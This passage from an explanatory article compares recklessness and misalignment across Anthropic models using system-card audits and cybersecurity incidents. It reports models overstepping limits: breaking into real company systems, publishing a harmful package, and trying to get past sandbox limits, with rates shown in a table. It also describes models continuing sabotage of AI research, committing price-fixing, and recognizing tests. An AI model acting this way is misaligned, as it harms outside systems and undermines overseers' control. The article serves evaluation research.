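| Mythos Preview (April) | Well above Opus 4.6 | Less reckless than Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Below Mythos Preview | Much less reckless than the two previous Opus models |
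| Mythos 5 (June) | Above all earlier models | Slightly more reckless than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 (July) | Above Opus 4.8, but not above Mythos 5 overall | Much less reckless than recent models |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Above all earlier models | Slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5, less than Mythos 5 |

The scores in different cards aren't on the same scale. The audit grew to about 2,600 investigations per model for Anthropic's card on Opus 4.8 and about 2,900 for Mythos 5, and the investigators changed too. But for each card, Anthropic reruns some older models through the current version of the audit, so comparisons within a card are sound.

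Recklessness has generally fallen over time, but not steadily with capability. Mythos Preview was more capable and less reckless than Opus 4.6, but capability and recklessness both rose with Mythos 5. The least reckless models have often been slightly behind the most capable one available. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary, describes Fable 5.1 as clearly the most capable public model at its release, but Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour in it than in Opus 5.

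A model can also behave better than others in one way and worse in a related way. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was much less reckless than recent models but ignored explicit restrictions slightly more often than Mythos 5 did. The later Mythos 5.1 ignored them less often than earlier models did.

Opus 5 is also an example of how misbehaviour differs from risk. When its safeguards block a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 can take over. The combined system scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 alone, but Anthropic still considers it safer because Opus 4.8 is less able to do harm.

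### Incidents during cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The task was to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real, and published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognized its target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but another configuration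 error kept the session running.

To compare models, Anthropic simulated these situations. In one, the model had to solve a cybersecurity exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In another, it had an ordinary coding task that it couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in the exercise or tried to get past the sandbox's limits.

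| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to get past the sandbox's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasizes that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the exercise, but neither did better than Opus 4.6, a much older and less capable model. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6, and with 150 runs per model, the gap is probably not due to chance. In the sandbox, however, Mythos 5.1 did best of all the models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in both scenarios, although its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 in the sandbox.

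Capability doesn't predict these results well. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable than its leading models, had the lowest rate of severe harm. A weaker model may do less harm only because it doesn't find a way to do it. To measure willingness rather than skill, Anthropic made the harmful steps easy in a third scenario, which was based on an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained in a way that encouraged cheating carried it out in 38% of runs.

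The training of Mythos 5 also shows that recklessness doesn't depend only on capability. Anthropic trained one version with some impossible tasks, rewarding the model for accepting failure, and another version without these tasks. It released the version trained without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic's tests had shown only a small difference in alignment between the two. The company now considers this decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual recklessness.

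### Whether the models were careless or mistaken

The replays show selection bias. In replays of its own incident, Mythos 5 held back from the next harmful step only 23% of the time, less often than any other model. In replays of the record from Opus 4.7, Opus 4.7 held back only 17% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 held back about 82% of the time. Ranking the models using only one model's record would therefore have been misleading.

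Anthropic also changed the evidence in the records and ran them again. This helps to separate poor judgement from a lack of caution, which is difficult with a pilot who has already flown into cloud. Without changes, Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the real company's system in 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction not to access it reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's actions therefore seem to have depended on whether it had permission, which it rarely checked.

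Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5, by contrast, more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of single commands without the rest of the session, were much more likely to recognize them as coming from a real system. This suggests that trying to complete the task distorted the model's reading of the evidence, much as pilots who flew on into bad weather may have remembered the visibility as better than it was. An honest mistake about the facts doesn't fully explain this behaviour.

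Researchers can change a model's internal state and repeat a task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that when researchers strengthened patterns in Mythos Preview associated with being cautious or analytical, the model deliberated more and took fewer destructive actions. Strengthening patterns associated with calm or relaxation had the opposite effect.

### Why earlier tests gave no clear warning

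Anthropic says its tests of Mythos 5 before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. The audit had found Mythos 5 only slightly more reckless than Opus 4.8, but in the later cybersecurity scenario it caused severe harm about twice as often. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that both gave conflicting signs about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution.

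Outside testers had seen some hints. The UK AI Security Institute ran a test like the one described earlier, in which models continue a record of undermining AI research. Anthropic's June system card reports that Mythos 5 actively continued in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for the released version of Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. An early version of Mythos Preview had continued in 12% of cases in the earlier test. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 described price-fixing as wrong, then did it anyway, sometimes reasoning that nobody in a simulation could be harmed. These hints were correct, but they came from artificial situations and couldn't show how far the model would go in others.

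### Task length and METR's time horizon

Most of these tests give each model one average score. METR instead uses a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take a skilled person longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The calculation is simple if we assume that the odds of failure double whenever the task is twice as long. A model with a time horizon of h hours then fails at a task of t hours with probability

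t / (t + h)

A model with a one-hour horizon would fail at 20% of 15-minute tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon would fail at less than 1% of those tasks, but still at 20% of tasks lasting 6 hours 45 minutes. If people gave it work of that length, its raw failure rate would be the same as the weaker model's on 15-minute tasks. Comparing their horizons would show the improvement, because horizons place both models on a common scale.

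These horizons are close to METR's actual figures. On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. It found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Going from one hour to 27 in those 20 months implies slightly slower growth, with a doubling about every 4.2 months. But the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the one-hour figure.

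A time horizon measures skill, not caution. Task length is only one kind of difficulty, and it doesn't measure stakes, since deleting a company's only backup takes seconds. Researchers could fit a similar curve to show how the risk of destructive actions changes with task length. If the risk rose steeply, a low rate on one-hour tasks would be weak evidence that an agent could safely be left working all weekend.

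### Limits of fixed tests

A fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. If Mythos Preview's 0.3% came from three destructive runs in 1,000, its true rate could be from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Researchers would need about 16,000 runs of each model to show reliably that a successor had halved a rate of 0.3%. They could do this more easily than a hospital could, but repeating the same 50 scenarios would still tell them little about how the models would behave in a new one.

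Models may also notice that they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute asked models to tell records of real use from artificial copies. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, Mythos Preview 72% and Opus 4.7 60%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Anthropic found that Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than other recent models did, but couldn't explain why. When Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Opus 4.8 that are linked to recognizing tests, the model's behaviour changed only moderately.

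The cybersecurity incidents show that a model can behave worse in a test than in real work, because it may treat simulated harm as acceptable. The more common worry is that it will behave better. In every run of the replicated exercise where a model did severe harm, it had described at least part of the situation as fake. It was right, so the 82% for Mythos 5 may overstate how badly the model would behave if it knew the people and systems were real. The investigator was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in everyday use.

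Old tests can't represent work that people haven't yet given to AI agents. Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company, compared with eight in the replay test. Each run that led to an incident lasted at least ten hours. Anthropic is now adding tests with thousands of steps, impossible tasks and several agents working together. These will cover the mistakes of 2026 better, but the next generation of models may do a kind of work that none of the tests include.

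### Two models on two workloads

A better comparison would run the older and newer models on both the old work and the new. The invented figures below assume 10,000 tasks for each combination of model and work. One unit of harm equals the average harm from an incident involving the older model on the old work.

| | Old workload | New workload |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 destructive actions, 40 units of harm | 200 destructive actions, 800 units of harm |
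| Newer model | 10 destructive actions, 15 units of harm | 60 destructive actions, 360 units of harm |

Everyday records cover only the older model on the old work and the newer model on the new work. They show destructive actions rising from 40 to 60 and harm increasing ninefold. But on the same work, whether old or new, the newer model does less than half as much harm as the older one, so the change in work accounts for the whole increase.

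The same records are also consistent with the opposite result. If the older model would have taken only 50 destructive actions on the new workload, the newer model would be more dangerous on that workload, even though it was safer on the old one. The only way to find out is to give the older model the new tasks.

The older model may be unable to do much of the new work, so researchers should report how many tasks each model completed, abandoned or damaged. A model that gives up early has little chance to do harm. Researchers should also keep permissions and supervision the same for both models. They could then repeat the comparison with less supervision of the newer model to learn what effect that has.

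Researchers should report results separately by difficulty and by stakes. They could measure difficulty by how long a person would need or how often a reference model fails, and stakes by the worst damage the agent's permissions would allow. A newer model might be safer on long tasks with limited permissions but more dangerous on short ones with access to shared databases, and an average over all tasks could hide that difference.

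To avoid the bias in the replay tests, researchers should take the tasks from ordinary sessions that they select before they know how any model behaved. They can include extra high-stakes tasks if they then weight each kind of task by its share of everyday work. For example, high-stakes tasks might make up 1% of everyday work but half of the test, and a model might be destructive in 2% of them and 0.1% of the others. Its raw rate in the test would be 1.05%, but its estimated rate in everyday work would be 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%.
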